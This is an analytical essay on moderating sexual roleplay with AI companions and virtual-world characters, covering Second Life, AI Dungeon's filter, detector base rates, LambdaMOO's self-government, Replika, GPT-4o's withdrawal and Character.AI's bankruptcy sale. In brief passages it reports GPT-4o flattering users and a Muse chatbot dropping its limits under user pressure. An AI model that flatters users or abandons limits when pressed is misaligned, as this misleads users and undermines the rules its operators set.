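The Metaculture's *What on earth is going on with Second Life?* (2024) found the marketplace violations obvious, but noted that some of the other claims were unsupported and that the interviews were anonymous. It was harsher about Linden Lab, which took most of a week to say it was investigating. By then, sellers were organising a petition for a public answer, and one well-known shop had stopped selling child avatars.

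In March, Linden Lab's owner, Brad Oberwager (Oberwolf Linden in Second Life), published *Official Statement From Executive Chairman Oberwolf Linden*, which promised an investigation with outside help. He wrote that early findings suggested some accusations were unfounded, but also called the affair "a harsh wake-up call". On 2 May he announced a finding that staff had followed the company's guidelines, including unwritten ethical ones.

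Modemworld.me reported that the same announcement included personnel changes, a programme to improve management, and new internal rules on conflicts of interest and the appearance of favouritism. These changes are consistent with the finding, since a company can find no violation and still see that its rules were too loose. But Oberwager gave residents only a short summary and told them that at some point the community "has to trust" Linden Lab. That was a lot to ask of people who had just read accusations against the staff who judge their cases. An outside investigator's report, with names removed, would have been more convincing whatever it concluded.

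An AI company's staff may also be able to read intimate conversations, which is another power they could abuse. At a minimum, the company should record which employee opened which conversation and why, and send complaints about reviewers to someone outside the reviewers' team.

### AI Dungeon's filter

AI Dungeon is a text adventure from the company Latitude in which players type what they do and a language model continues the story. In 2021 the model was OpenAI's GPT-3. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude learned early that year that players were publishing stories about the sexual exploitation of children and raised the matter with OpenAI. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, drawing on a Wired report, attributes more of the initiative to OpenAI, saying that its own monitoring had found such stories and that it demanded immediate action.

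In late April, Latitude switched on a filter for sexual content involving minors without telling players. TechSpot's *Machine learning text adventure AI Dungeon now censored* reported that the filter treated "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop" as a violation. With no explanation from Latitude, players shared examples like this one and guessed at the reasons. On 27 April, the company published a blog post explaining the test and admitting that its failure to warn the community had affected moderators as well as players.

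Few players defended the banned content. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* quotes a player who wrote that almost everyone might accept this ban, but that Latitude would go on to forbid other things. Latitude promised to keep allowing consensual adult content, violence and swearing.

The other complaint was about privacy. Latitude's moderators read flagged stories, including ones that players had never published. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* described the anger this caused. Many players had thought of their unpublished stories as something like a diary, but an innocent phrase about a laptop could now get a story flagged and read by a stranger.

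Latitude later acknowledged that its automatic bans had wrongly punished some players and that staff had continued to read stories until August 2021. It also acknowledged that the model's training data had contained unsafe material, so many of the players involved weren't at fault, and the company had sometimes punished them for text the model wrote.

Latitude now asks players who publish stories to set a content rating and gives them an AI tool that suggests one, according to its *AI Dungeon Community Guidelines*.

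### Why most flags are wrong

Better software would have spared AI Dungeon the laptop, but even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a service has a million conversations, of which 1,000 break the rule. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent conversations. It then produces:

- 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 correct flags
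- 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 false alarms

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, or about 9 per cent. If each conversation belonged to a different person, an operator that banned everyone flagged would punish more than ten innocent people for each guilty one.

A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the table, the second check keeps 90 per cent of the real violations and 5 per cent of the false alarms. Human reviewers then uphold 95 per cent of the violations and 2 per cent of the false alarms that remain.

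| After | Real violations | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Second check | 855 | 500 | 63% |
| Human review | 812 | 10 | 99% |

The second check also reduces the time people would need to review the detector's flags from about 910 hours to about 113, at five minutes per flag. However, the three steps together miss 188 violations, compared with 50 for the detector alone.

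Two models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, such as flagging a story about an innocent family dinner. If the second check let through half of the false alarms instead of 5 per cent, only about 15 per cent of the flags reaching the reviewers would be correct. The operator should therefore test the second check on conversations that the first wrongly flagged, rather than on a fresh sample.

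Missed violations are harder to study. With fifty of them among 989,060 unflagged conversations, an operator would have to read about 20,000 private conversations, almost all innocent, to find each one on average. The operator can instead write its own test violations and see how many the detector catches, but these won't include tricks its staff haven't thought of.

False alarms also add up for each person. Someone who has 100 innocent conversations, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false flag, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one flag and an 8 per cent chance of three or more. A "three strikes" rule based on unreviewed flags would eventually penalise most heavy users, even if they had done nothing wrong. People who roleplay a lot would reach three flags sooner, because their stories contain more of the words that set off a detector.

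Sulake's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Habbo* (2026) describes a ladder of this kind, with 13 steps from an alert through mutes and increasingly long suspensions to termination. Software can apply some of the penalties automatically. Users can appeal to a human moderator, and Sulake adjusts the software when many appeals succeed. In PC Gamer's *Habbo Hotel*, one long-time player says that the filter flags harmless words and sometimes causes accidental sanctions. The early steps are at least mild, so a single false alarm does a user little harm.

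Appeals are a weaker check on rules about sexual content, because someone wrongly accused of sexual roleplay with a childlike character may choose to lose their account rather than ask a stranger to read the conversation. A low number of successful appeals could therefore mean that the decisions are good, or that people are too embarrassed to challenge them.

### Correcting the model or punishing the user

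When a Second Life resident breaks a rule, Linden Lab can act only on the resident or on what the resident has built. An AI company can also change how the AI character behaves. In the case of the man whose companion began to talk like a teenager, the company could have the character keep to her adult age or end the scene, without sanctioning his account.

The company should usually start by correcting the model. This prevents the same failure in other people's conversations, and the company doesn't have to decide what the man intended. It doesn't need to know who he is either, so the engineers can work from a copy of the conversation without his name. If he was innocent, the only effect on him is a slightly different reply.

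But a clumsy correction can annoy everybody at once, as the players with 8-year-old laptops found, so the company should first test it on the harmless requests in its audit that resemble violations.

Correction is also not enough for someone who keeps trying. Suppose a model wrongly complies with one forbidden request in 200. A user who makes a single request will almost certainly fail, but one who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once about 39 per cent of the time. The company can keep lowering the failure rate, but a suspension stops the attempts. A reasonable division would be:

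| What happened | The model | The user |
|---|---|---|
| The character became childlike without being asked | Correct it | No action |
| The user asked once, the character refused, and the user moved on | Leave it | No action, or a reminder of the rule |
| The user asked and the character complied | Correct it | Warn |
| The user kept trying new approaches after a warning | Correct any that worked | Suspend, then ban |
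| The user published a sexualised child character | Correct the review process | Remove the character and suspend or ban |
| The user uploaded real abuse images or described abusing a real child | Correct any bad reply | Close the account, keep the evidence and report it |

The third row is the most debatable, because some people would ban the user at once, as Linden Lab may do for sexual ageplay. But in Second Life two adults choose what their avatars do, whereas here the company's product took part. A warning also makes the next case clearer, because a user who has been warned can't plausibly claim not to know the rule. The warning should quote the rule, and the company should send it only after a person has reviewed the case.

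The company should decide whether to report someone to the authorities separately from whether to punish him. A report is meant to protect a real child, so the decision should depend on whether a real child may be involved, not on how offensive the story is. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes reports to the police, but doesn't require them to search for it. Linden Lab also works with the centre. Sending the centre thousands of invented stories would make its staff's work harder, because they would have the same base-rate problem as the company.

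### Detection in private conversations

Any of these decisions may require someone to read a conversation that the user thought was private. The case for reading it is strongest when a real child may be in danger, because nobody else is present to raise the alarm. However, people tell AI companions about their health, marriages and sex lives, and most of them have done nothing wrong. In the base-rate example, reviewers who checked every flagged conversation would read nearly 10,000 innocent ones to find 950 violations.

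An operator can reduce the intrusion by having software check each reply as the model produces it. If the check finds a problem, the model writes something else, and nobody needs to read or keep the exchange. People would then read only the most serious flagged exchanges, conversations that users report, and appeals. The operator can scrutinize published characters much more closely, since their creators have chosen to show them to strangers.

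A platform could also show reviewers only the flagged passage, without the user's name. This protects the user but makes mistakes more likely. Sulake warns that its system classifies single lines of chat, so it may count fictional roleplay or a discussion of the news as a violation. A reviewer who sees one sentence from the middle of a story could make similar mistakes. It seems best to show reviewers the passage first, then let them open more of the conversation, after recording a reason, before imposing any penalty.

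If only the user holds the key that decrypts a conversation, as Meta has promised for a confidential version of Muse, the company can't search the conversation afterwards. It can still build limits into the model and act on what users choose to report. Relying on these methods would miss some abusers, but it would also make wrongful bans and snooping by employees much rarer. That may be a fair trade-off for ordinary adult roleplay, though it is harder to defend on a service that knows it has many teenage users.

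The operator should explain whichever approach it chooses before the first flag. AI Dungeon's players would probably have disliked the filter anyway, but they learned that people were reading flagged stories at the same time as they learned that the filter could mistake a mention of a laptop for a mention of a child.

### Published figures

Sulake's report covers Habbo in the European Union from 17 February to 31 December 2025. Users sent in 248,967 notices, and Sulake's automated systems flagged 5,008,061 lines of chat, about 20 for every notice. Sulake gives no error rate for these systems, so many of the flagged lines could be fiction mistaken for rule-breaking. There is no public count of how many of Linden Lab's 350 to 400 daily reports were justified.

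There are no known comparable figures for AI characters in 2025 or 2026, though some companies may include them in broader reports without listing them separately. A count of flags or bans alone wouldn't be much use, because it rises both when users behave worse and when the detector gets worse. To judge enforcement, outsiders would need the share of flags that human reviewers upheld, the share of appeals that succeeded, and the number of cases in which the company decided its model was at fault.

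## What community norms can and cannot do

An operator needs fewer moderators if its users keep one another in line. LambdaMOO, Pavel Curtis's text-only world, relied almost entirely on its users to do this from December 1992 to May 1996.

### The programmers withdraw

Curtis opened LambdaMOO to testers in October 1990 and announced it officially in February 1991, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *LambdaMOO*. LambdaMOO's opening message warned newcomers that they might dislike what others said or did and that "it is wise to be careful who you associate with".

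When LambdaMOO had few users, each of its wizards (administrators) settled quarrels as they saw fit. As the population grew, the wizards added blacklists and commands for suspending people but still couldn't keep up, according to a history from Stanford. In December 1992 they announced that they would stop intervening in social matters and only maintain and improve the software.

Curtis wrote in *Mudding* that many of the social mechanisms found elsewhere also operate in text worlds. But within four months, LambdaMOO's roughly 1,500 regular users needed to make a decision together and had no way to do so.

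### An assault by text

One evening in March 1993, a character called Mr. Bungle used a program in LambdaMOO's crowded living room to display text in which other people's characters appeared to perform sexual acts. Their owners hadn't agreed to this and couldn't prevent it. Other users threw him out of the room, but the program worked from anywhere in the building, and he continued until a long-standing user trapped his character with another program.

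Julian Dibbell reported the case in The Village Voice's *A Rape in Cyberspace* (1993) and retold it at a public discussion transcribed in the MIT Communications Forum's *Democracy in Cyberspace* (1994). He noticed the victims' messages mixed outrage with annoyance. The victims knew nobody had touched them, but they felt something worse than a prank had happened. One of them, a woman in Seattle, asked the wizards to "toad" Mr. Bungle, which in LambdaMOO meant deleting the character permanently.

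Only a wizard could delete him, and the wizards had just promised to stay out of such disputes. Users therefore had to show that the community wanted him deleted, but they agreed on little except that he had behaved badly. Some pointed out that no rule forbade what he had done, and wanted to create laws and courts first. Others wanted the wizards to govern again.

A more technical group recommended the "gag" command, which hides a chosen character's text from the person who uses it. Gagging Mr. Bungle would have spared the victims from seeing his text, but everyone else in the room would still have seen it unless they gagged him too. Many women also objected to having to protect themselves. The self-described anarchists were in the most awkward position, because they opposed rules and police but several of them badly wanted Mr. Bungle gone. They argued that deletion was a kind of banishment,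 not an execution.

On the third day, users talked for hours without reaching a decision. A wizard who was present concluded that there was a consensus and quietly deleted the character. He may have been right, but nobody had voted, so there was no way to check.

Mr. Bungle's owner soon returned with a new internet account and a character called Dr. Jest. People recognised his style but were surprisingly calm about his return. Dibbell thought that many of them saw the deletion as a symbolic punishment for a symbolic crime, and that it had already served its purpose. *Jennifer Mnookin reads LambdaMoo case* (Mnookin 1998) describes users' numerous efforts within LambdaMOO to define such an assault and to distinguish speech from action.

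### Petitions, ballots and arbitrators

Curtis had been away on business throughout. When he came back, he created a system of petitions, which he hoped would be "the last socio-technical decision imposed on LambdaMOO by wizardly fiat". Jennifer Mnookin quoted this in a talk printed in MIT's *Conference Proceedings of Virtue and Virtuality* (1996).

Any LambdaMoo user could start a petition. Stanford's *The Government of LambdaMoo* explains that a petition had to be technically feasible, safe for the software and unlikely to conflict with real-world law. With enough signatures, it became a ballot, which stayed open for two weeks and passed if yes votes outnumbered no votes by two to one. The wizards then had to carry out the result.

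Amy Bruckman, a researcher who ran a smaller world called MediaMOO, told the MIT Communications Forum that a petition in a community of 8,000 needed 177 signatures to become a ballot. In March 1994 there were 21 active petitions and one ballot. Petitions rarely became ballots, but nearly all the ballots passed.

An early ballot on LambdaMOO set up a way to settle disputes. By 1996 this had become binding arbitration by volunteers who had been members for at least four months. An arbitrator heard both sides and proposed a remedy, which the other arbitrators could overturn by majority vote. The remedy could be almost anything within LambdaMOO, including deletion, but it could affect only the parties and couldn't require anything of them in real life.

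The system could work quickly. In early 1994, someone sent an obscene message to every character described as female, including Bruckman's. A neutral mediator heard both sides and suspended the sender's programming rights for three months. The case took about three days. Without those rights he could not repeat the offence, but he could stay in the community.

### Why self-government faltered

Mnookin found that LambdaMOO's penalties worked on people who cared about their characters and reputations. They had little effect on people who didn't, and those people were the most likely to cause serious trouble.

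In one case she studied, arbitrators banished a persistent harasser for 120 days and blocked the site the harasser connected from. Another character soon began behaving the same way, and arbitrators had it deleted. Then a third appeared, whose owner admitted to controlling all three. One arbitrator proposed publishing the sites the harasser had used, but users protested that LambdaMOO had promised them privacy, and the other arbitrators rejected the idea.

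Residents did find ways to make punishment more effective. They treated disputes as "between typists, not between characters", so a penalty applied to every character a person owned. They also limited population growth, mainly to reduce delays. The limit created an eight-week waiting list for new characters, which made losing one a harsher penalty. AI services face a similar problem with banned users who open new accounts. A short wait before a new account can publish characters would make a ban harsher in a similar way, without requiring an identity document.

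Bruckman's explanation was that politics took too much time. Each petition had its own mailing list, and a few people with hours to spare wrote most of the messages. To illustrate the tone, she randomly picked one of the last 1,000 messages on the main political list. It called another user a "fascist bitch". She said the message was typical, though one message is a tiny sample. She also complained that one ballot undid another because nobody was responsible for an overall plan.

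Bruckman's own experience suggests that better manners and real names wouldn't have been enough. MediaMOO admitted only media researchers, who used their own names. In November 1993 she gave it an elected council and let the council decide how to make decisions. Voters could remove a council member within an hour. One member insisted on consensus, and apparently only a consensus could have changed that. Almost immediately, the council had to deal with a harassment complaint from one of its members, and then it argued bitterly about admissions. Bruckman closed the council after less than a year. Michael Day, a former councillor, remarked that MediaMOO seemed to be managing without it.

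Bruckman concluded that a world can't really be democratic unless its members own the machine it runs on. She had never quite given up control of MediaMOO, and even opinions she labelled as personal carried too much weight. LambdaMOO's users could instruct the wizards, but the wizards still did the work and took the abuse.

According to Stanford, LambdaMOO ballots on a bill of rights and a constitution failed in 1995. In spring 1996, Mnookin described LambdaMOO as a flourishing, though contentious, young democracy. Less than four weeks later, on 16 May, the wizards took back the power to make social decisions. In a statement quoted by a Hacker News user, they said that after three and a half years nobody had found a way to stop disruptive players from creating "an intolerably hostile working environment for the wizards". They also called the idea of making only technical decisions "untenable".

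Both descriptions may be fair. Former users on Hacker News remembered a generous community with few serious troublemakers, but even a few can make an administrator's life miserable without most people noticing. The wizards' second point matters more for AI companies. Deleting a character took one command, but it also meant judging a person. Changes to a companion's memory or model likewise affect relationships, even when engineers regard them as maintenance.

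### How roleplay groups govern themselves

Smaller groups had an easier task than LambdaMOO, because their members had usually come for the same kind of story. Their norms are mostly unwritten and vary from group to group, but four are common:

- **Consent out of character.** Before a scene begins, the players agree to it as themselves. A character's "no" may be part of the story, so players make real objections outside it, for example in double brackets.
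- **Agreed limits.** Each player names subjects to leave out, and can add to the list later. This saves people from having to object in the middle of a scene, when they may feel pressure to continue.
- **Marked rooms.** The group keeps some kinds of scene in particular places and tells people before they enter. Bowers (2007), in *All the World's a Stage*, a column about roleplay in the online game World of Warcraft, wrote that most people who tried erotic roleplay there kept it to private chat channels.
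- **Expulsion.** A player who ignores the other norms loses the group's company. The group can do this without proving anything to an outsider, because its members only have to decide whom they want to play with.

Mr. Bungle broke the first three norms at once. Expulsion protects only the group that uses it, and the person can join another group whose members know nothing about him. A group may also expel someone by mistake or for being unpopular, and a small circle of friends is unlikely to offer an appeal.

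These norms also depend on the players being adults. A 15-year-old can say yes in double brackets as easily as anyone else, and the other players have no way to check anyone's age.

### Koster's declaration of rights

Groups also need some protection from operators. In January 2000 the game designer Raph Koster drafted a "Declaration of the Rights of Avatars", based on the French declaration of 1789 and the American Bill of Rights. He published it that August, along with other administrators' objections, in *Declaring the Rights of Players* (Koster, 2000).

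Several of its 19 articles concern punishment. Operators may punish people only for acts that a published code of conduct already prohibited. They must account for their decisions, and they may search private communications only with good reason. Members should have a say in changes to the code, but the operator makes the final decision. The wizard who deleted Mr. Bungle acted improperly by these standards, because no code covered the offence. Koster allowed exceptions to some of these protections for threats to the world's survival, but Mr. Bungle didn't pose such a threat.

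The administrators Koster consulted objected on several grounds:

- The server is private property, so rights for users take away rights from its owner.
- Existing law already protects users, because they are real people.
- A game may need to break some of these rules to work as a game.
- An owner owes nothing to people merely because they have become attached to the place.

Koster replied to the third that the rights apply out of character. He answered the fourth by comparing the owner to someone who invites people to camp on an empty lot with an uncovered mineshaft. The owner may not have promised them anything, but the invitation creates some responsibility. This answer also works fairly well for AI companions, since the company invites the attachment and often charges for it.

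The property objection is harder to answer, and Koster largely conceded it. He thought the declaration was a waste of time as a document for players, who had no power to enforce it. He considered most of it common sense for administrators, and rewrote it as advice in plain English. One administrator said that a businessman might claim to support the declaration but wouldn't put it in a contract and risk lawsuits.

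Koster later did roughly that. He announced in *Declaring the Rights of Metaplace Users* that his company's platform, Metaplace, would model its terms of service on the declaration, with commitments to privacy, free speech and due process.

Another administrator told Koster not to start treating "AI avatars" as people. The declaration doesn't require anyone to do so, because its rights rest on the claim that an avatar represents an actual person. If it were applied to a companion service, it would protect the user's conversations and right to an explanation, but the company could still redesign the character.

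### The guild that came back

In September 2007 Blizzard, the company that runs World of Warcraft, disbanded Abhorrent Taboo, a guild (a formal association of players) for erotic roleplay. The lawyer Klinger (2007) described the allegations that members sometimes played minors in sexual scenes, and that the guild let real minors take part and didn't check anyone's age.

The guild immediately re-formed as Vile Anathema. One of its leaders told an interviewer that it was recruiting again and that a member who worked for Blizzard had helped. No independent source confirms that the employee helped, but the guild could have returned quickly without an insider. Blizzard had removed its name and structure but evidently left enough of its members free to start another guild.

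Klinger objected that companies were suppressing roleplay that was legal for American adults because it was illegal elsewhere, for example in Germany and Israel. He called this private law, and thought the only solution was to separate players by country. His argument has some force for adults playing with adults. It doesn't apply to a guild that admits children, and if the allegations were true, Blizzard had a good reason to intervene whatever the members had agreed among themselves.

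Blizzard later targeted a place instead of a group. The Goldshire Inn, on one of the game's servers, was notorious for erotic roleplay. Tom's Hardware reported that a father cancelled his son's account after finding the boy and his friends laughing at the roleplay on screen, and that Blizzard said it would patrol the inn. Players had in effect created a marked room, but it had no age check, and its reputation attracted children instead of keeping them out.

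### Groups around AI characters

Users of AI companions also try to enforce their norms on the companions. In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied what people do when a companion makes discriminatory remarks. They collected 77 complaints from seven social media platforms, including Reddit, TikTok and Xiaohongshu, and interviewed 20 experienced users for one to two hours each. The interviewees also talked to biased companions and tried to correct them while explaining their thinking aloud.

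The study identified seven strategies, ranging from gentle persuasion to expressions of anger. Some users thought of the companion as a machine, some as a baby, and some as a "cosplayer" whose offensive remarks came from its role and not from a flaw in the AI itself. Someone with this last view has a reason to edit the character's description before arguing with it.

Fan and colleagues interviewed people who had already tried to correct a companion and had posted about it, so the interviews can't show how many users would try this. The study covered discrimination, not sexual behaviour, but persuasion could influence both. A user who can talk a companion out of a sexist remark may also be able to talk it out of a limit the company intended.

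This kind of correction also has less effect than a group norm. All of LambdaMOO's users benefited when it suspended somebody's programming rights, but a user's correction of a companion may last only as long as the conversation or the stored memory, and the next user meets the same fault unless they adopt the same instructions.

Forums about companions have more familiar rules, which apply to their human members. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,506 of the highest-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. The researchers grouped the posts by subject and used an AI model to classify them. A second model agreed only moderately with the first, so the finer classifications are uncertain, but this uncertainty doesn't extend to the forum's rules.

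Moderators require members to respect one another's privacy, put warnings on sensitive material, and report offenders instead of confronting them. They prohibit politics and any discussion of whether AI is conscious, because it "tends to derail what the community is about". Moderators therefore don't have to settle these arguments, and members can still have them elsewhere. MediaMOO would have benefited from a similar rule.

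It is much less clear how moderators of such forums handle sexual posts, or companions who look young. A content warning lets adults avoid a sexual post, but it doesn't help moderators decide whether the companion pictured looks 25 or 15. The problem could easily come up on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where pictures of users with their companions are among the most viewed posts. Moderators can remove the post, but the companion remains in the member's private account.

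### Can a model refuse like a partner?

Roleplay norms relied on a partner who could refuse and on neighbours who could see what was happening. An AI company can imitate such a partner fairly easily. The character can ask about limits before a scene, remember them, and drop the role when the user types an agreed word. These measures protect the user for about the same reason they work between people.

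A human partner who says no can leave, remember the incident and tell the rest of the group. When a chatbot character refuses, however, the user can usually rephrase the request or start again without harming his reputation. Muse, for example, first set limits on its imitation of the performer Vanniall and then gave way. Its refusal also didn't represent Vanniall's wishes, because nobody had asked her.

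A company can make refusals firmer by applying a limit across all of a user's conversations, so that a new chat doesn't reset it, and by ending a scene after repeated pressure. A model can also refuse where a shy or frightened human partner might go along with something to avoid a quarrel. But the model's limits are the company's rules, and the company should write and defend them as such, not present them as the character's consent.

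### Shared characters and user panels

If several people talked to one character in the same room, they would see one another's requests and could object or call a moderator, as people did in LambdaMOO's living room. This would probably discourage some behaviour, but people who wanted sexual roleplay would move to a private chat, as most of Bowers's players did. An audience can also encourage the worst requests, as happened with Microsoft's Tay.

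On services with user-made characters, other users can at least see a character's published description. That helps only if somebody acts on their reports, and the Character.AI character that described itself as a paedophile stayed up for months.

User panels might contribute more by advising on the rules. Trials so far have mostly involved general assistants. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. The trial showed that this is feasible. But broad principles such as fairness do not settle most of the difficult decisions about a romantic companion, and a sample of the public may include few people who use one.

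Some virtual worlds consulted their users in narrower ways. Habbo's users proposed words for its approved list, and residents' objections led Linden Lab to exempt some infant avatars from its modesty layer. In both cases, users knew about practical problems that the company had missed, and the company kept the final decision. Similarly, the only part of MediaMOO's government that survived was a committee that advised Bruckman on whom to admit.

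How a company chooses the panel matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of users want much looser sexual rules and are 20 times as likely as everyone else to volunteer. They would make up about 51 per cent of a panel of volunteers:

(0.05 × 20) / (0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.51

Drawing names at random would bring their share back to about 5 per cent, if the people invited agreed to serve. Paying people to serve would help, since those with the most free time dominated LambdaMOO's politics.

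A panel could also help judge whether a published character looks like a child, because Linden Lab's test depends on what a reasonable observer would think. If each of nine adults is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. The gain would be smaller if they all misread the same drawing style. The panel would need only the character's picture and description, so nobody would have to read private conversations.

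## Changing a character that users are attached to

A user panel can advise on a rule, but the company has to apply it, sometimes to a character that people have talked to every night for two years. The best-known attempt, at the companion app Replika, went badly.

### Replika withdraws a feature

By early 2023, Replika's paid version included erotic roleplay. On 2 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Within days, Replika companions everywhere stopped taking part in sexual conversations.

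The order applied only to people in Italy and didn't require Luka to remove erotic roleplay for adults elsewhere. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the app had never been intended for erotic roleplay, though users pointed to its suggestive advertisements. The regulator probably influenced the timing, but Luka chose how far the change went and how suddenly it came.

Fabes (2026) recalls in *Me and My Bot* that users flooded Reddit with posts about grief and betrayal, including one from a user crying after a last loving conversation with a companion. The forum's moderators posted suicide prevention resources. Kuyda later acknowledged that, for these users, the companion's "personality was gone". In late March, Luka let people who had joined before February switch back to the earlier version, but newer customers didn't get that choice.

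With this, many of the people Luka had hurt got what they wanted. But the joining date was a poor way to decide who should have erotic roleplay, because it is no evidence of age. Luka had no age check at the time, so some of the customers who could switch back may have been teenagers.

### What users thought they had lost

*Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) treated the update as a natural experiment. It found that the update led users to feel that the character now in the app was no longer the same companion. Users who felt this more strongly tended to mourn more and value the new version less. Experiments showed the same pattern, so the mood on the forums is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

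In further studies, users of companion apps reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. They also mourned its loss more than the loss of various other products. These ratings come from existing users and don't show that a companion serves them as well as a friend would.

The finding about identity is more useful to an operator. Users may feel that a character has been replaced by someone else when the company thinks it is removing only one feature. Keeping the character's name, memories and manner the same might therefore soften the loss of the feature, though the researchers didn't test this.

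Later data suggest that continuity matters to users well beyond this one update. Fabes collected 5,504 Reddit posts from eight companion communities in July 2026 and had three AI models classify them. About 2,500 of the posts (45 per cent) concerned the user's own companion. Of these, 522 were mainly about continuity, which covered memory, changed personalities and moves to another service. Another 970 were about the relationship itself, but only about 78 of those (8 per cent) were about sex, so posts about continuity outnumbered them by nearly seven to one.

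The true ratio may be lower. Fabes searched for phrases such as "soulmate" and "bond with" but not for explicitly sexual ones, and all three models agreed on a post's topic only about half the time. Even so, a company that removes sexual content should prepare for questions about much more than sex.

*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026) covers a longer period, analysing 3,383 posts from 2017 to 2025 in which people described their own romantic or sexual relationships with AI. Over time, the discussion shifted from happy intimacy to platform rules, technical problems and consequences in people's lives. According to Fabes, only 6 per cent of the posts were openly positive about intimacy.

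This doesn't necessarily mean that the relationships became unhappier, because contented users have little reason to post, while an update gives thousands of people a reason to post on the same day. Neither study of Reddit followed individual users through an update, so De Freitas and colleagues' work remains the better evidence on how people react to updates.

### GPT-4o is withdrawn twice

OpenAI repeated part of Luka's mistake on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the models people could choose in ChatGPT. Some users had built companions on GPT-4o, and others liked its warmth. They protested so strongly that Sam Altman announced the next day that paying users could have it back. He later promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

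On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day before Valentine's Day. It explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

The second withdrawal was better planned, although 15 days barely counts as "plenty of notice". Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o by then, so the 0.1 per cent figure leaves out anyone who missed it but wouldn't or couldn't pay. On a service as large as ChatGPT, 0.1 per cent could still mean several hundred thousand people.

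OpenAI also had reasons to retire the model that were unrelated to cost or popularity. It had reversed the model's April 2025 update because the update flattered users, and the warmth that people missed may be hard to separate from the flattery. A company in this position can't treat users' affection for a model as proof that the model is good for them, but it shouldn't dismiss that affection either, because it sold them the product they became attached to.

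### Character.AI's restrictions

Character.AI users complained that characters had changed before anyone could establish that the company had changed them. In the summer of 2024, 404 Media's *‘No Bot is Themselves Anymore’* reported that characters had become curt, forgetful and repetitive. One woman talked to several versions of the same video-game character, each with its own personality, and found that they had become interchangeable. A spokesperson denied any "major changes" but said some users might have encountered a test.

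If that explanation was right, Character.AI had been experimenting on people's companions without telling them. But the users may have been mistaken, since one complaint on a forum can lead others to notice the same fault in their own chats. A version number in each chat would have let users and the company check.

The company then restricted minors, first with a separate model and later by ending their open-ended chats. In 2026 it also changed the adult service, replacing several popular models with a set called PipSqueak 2 and adding advertisements, usage limits, content filters and age checks, according to 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’*. Users formed at least five Reddit forums to resist the changes or find alternatives. The company's feedback thread about PipSqueak 2 drew 1,000 comments, nearly all negative.

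The company made so many unpopular changes within a short time that the revolt is poor evidence about any one of them. The thread is easier to interpret because it was about the model, but it is a small sample. An investor put Character.AI's audience at about 20 million monthly users in 2024. If the audience was still that size and every comment came from a different person, 0.005 per cent of users commented. The rest may have been satisfied or left without commenting.

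The next release was more careful. Character.AI's *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* (2026), published on 28 September, said existing chats would keep the style their users had chosen. PipSqueak 2 and an older style called Rawr remained available in a "Legacy" menu. Trusted testers and community members tried the new styles before the company released the styles to subscribers, and then to everyone else over the following days. It is hard to tell whether this won users back, because Character.AI filed for bankruptcy two weeks later.

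The revolt was probably not the main reason for Character.ai's bankruptcy. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company partly blamed its enormous legal costs, but said its business would have been unsustainable even without them. Running old models for a small number of loyal users also costs money, so a company that promises to keep a character available can do so only while it can afford to.

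### Who gets the chats

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI told its users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would try to sell the company under court supervision and would close the service if it found no suitable buyer. In the meantime, users could download their data or delete their accounts.

A new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition proposed to buy the app, the models and the chats for $10 million. Its name seems to be a joke about the characters' stock phrases, since one user had complained in 2024 about endless "smirking" and "a pang of" something. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent. Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy and age checks would lapse when the sale closed.

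A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. The data linked each chat to the user's profile and internet address, along with risk scores for users the company had flagged. The buyer wouldn't have had to honour requests to delete the data. Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it didn't sell personal information for money.

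The Justice Department's bankruptcy overseer and 39 states had already asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. The judge encouraged Character.AI to consider one but didn't require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). He did make the company name the investment firm behind the bidder, Octave Advisors, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

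Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. On 2 December, Character.ai denied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it was selling to a data buyer. It said that the chats would move with the service so that users could keep their characters and histories, and that the buyer would not receive accounts or data belonging to under-18s. The court still had to approve the sale and scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

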